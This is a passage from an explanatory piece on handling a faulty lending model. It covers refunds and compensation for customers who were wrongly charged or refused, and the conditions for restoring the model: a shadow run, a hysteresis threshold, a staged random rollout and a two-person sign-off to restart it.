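| Wrong entry in a credit file | Correct it and tell the lenders who received it | Decisions they have already made |

Refunds are the easiest to calculate. If a fault raised the rate on the $8,000 loan from 14.9% to 17.9%, the customer overpays by about $12 a month. After ten months, the lender owes her about $119 plus interest and should also cut her future payments.

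A wrong refusal is harder to put right. If the applicant borrowed elsewhere at 24.9%, the lender can pay her the difference, about $1,470 over three years. If she gave up on the car and lost a job she could no longer reach, a new loan offer won't undo the harm. She is also less likely to have documents proving her loss, so a lender that requires receipts will tend to exclude the people it harmed most. It would be fairer to pay everyone wrongly refused a modest fixed amount, and more to those who can show a larger loss.

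The lender should quickly contact people itself. Wonga had to tell customers within eight days whether they were included. The lender should address collections even sooner, because it shouldn't keep chasing payments on loans it may soon write off.

### Conditions for return

Before the lender resumes using the model, engineers should find the cause of the fault and test the repair on cases the model got wrong, along with a wider set it handled correctly. If they can't find the cause, normal-looking results are weak evidence that the model is fixed, since the fault may be intermittent. The lender should then replace that version or use it only for decisions that are easy to reverse.

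The repaired model next does a shadow run, in which the fallback still makes the actual decisions. Suppose repairs of this kind fail one time in five, and underwriters check 200 of the model's shadow decisions. If, as before, a sound model makes harmful errors in 2% of cases and a faulty one in 8%, the lender would expect four harmful errors from a sound model and 16 from a faulty one.

| Errors in 200 checked decisions | Probability that the fault remains |
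|---|---|
| 4 | Less than 0.1% |
| 7 | 2% |
| 8 | 8% |
| 9 | 27% |
| 10 | 62% |

The lender stops a model when the probability of a fault exceeds one third. If it used the same threshold to restore the model, it would do so after nine errors, when the probability of a fault was still more than one in four. A few more errors the next day could trigger another pause, and the lender would keep switching back and forth. Home thermostats avoid this by turning the heating on at, say, 18 degrees and off at 20. A lender might similarly require the probability of a fault to fall below 5% before restoring the model, which here means seven errors or fewer. A sound model would pass this test about 95% of the time and a faulty one less than 1% of the time.

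A stricter threshold keeps customers on the fallback for longer. At 50 checks a day, the 200 checks take four days, and if the model is sound, that delay does as much harm as 80 errors. Requiring 2,000 checks would take 40 days and do ten times as much harm, while adding little certainty about a fault of this size.

After the shadow run, the model can decide a limited share of cases. If the lender gives it a random 5%, underwriters can check all 50 of its decisions each day before the notices go out. Even if they missed every error, a faulty model would add only about 2.5 errors a day compared with the fallback. The lender can then raise the share to, say, 25% and finally to all cases. A random share is a better test than a set of easy applications, on which almost any model would do well. But it is too small to reveal rare faults, so the lender should also rerun the model on stored examples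 of unusual cases.

Some faults require extra checks before the lender lifts the pause. If the lender paused the model over an outcome gap, it should check that the gap has narrowed. If it paused the model because it couldn't reconstruct decisions, the model should pass a replay test. For drift, neither stage can show whether new borrowers will repay, so the lender should keep a cap on loan size until early payments look normal. But after a two-hour feed outage, the lender only needs to confirm that the data is fresh and complete and run a few test cases, and the model can be back the same afternoon.

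One person should be able to stop a model, but restarting it should take two people, at least one of whom has no stake in its sales. They should keep the fallback running on test cases for the first few weeks after the restart, because a repaired model may fail again.
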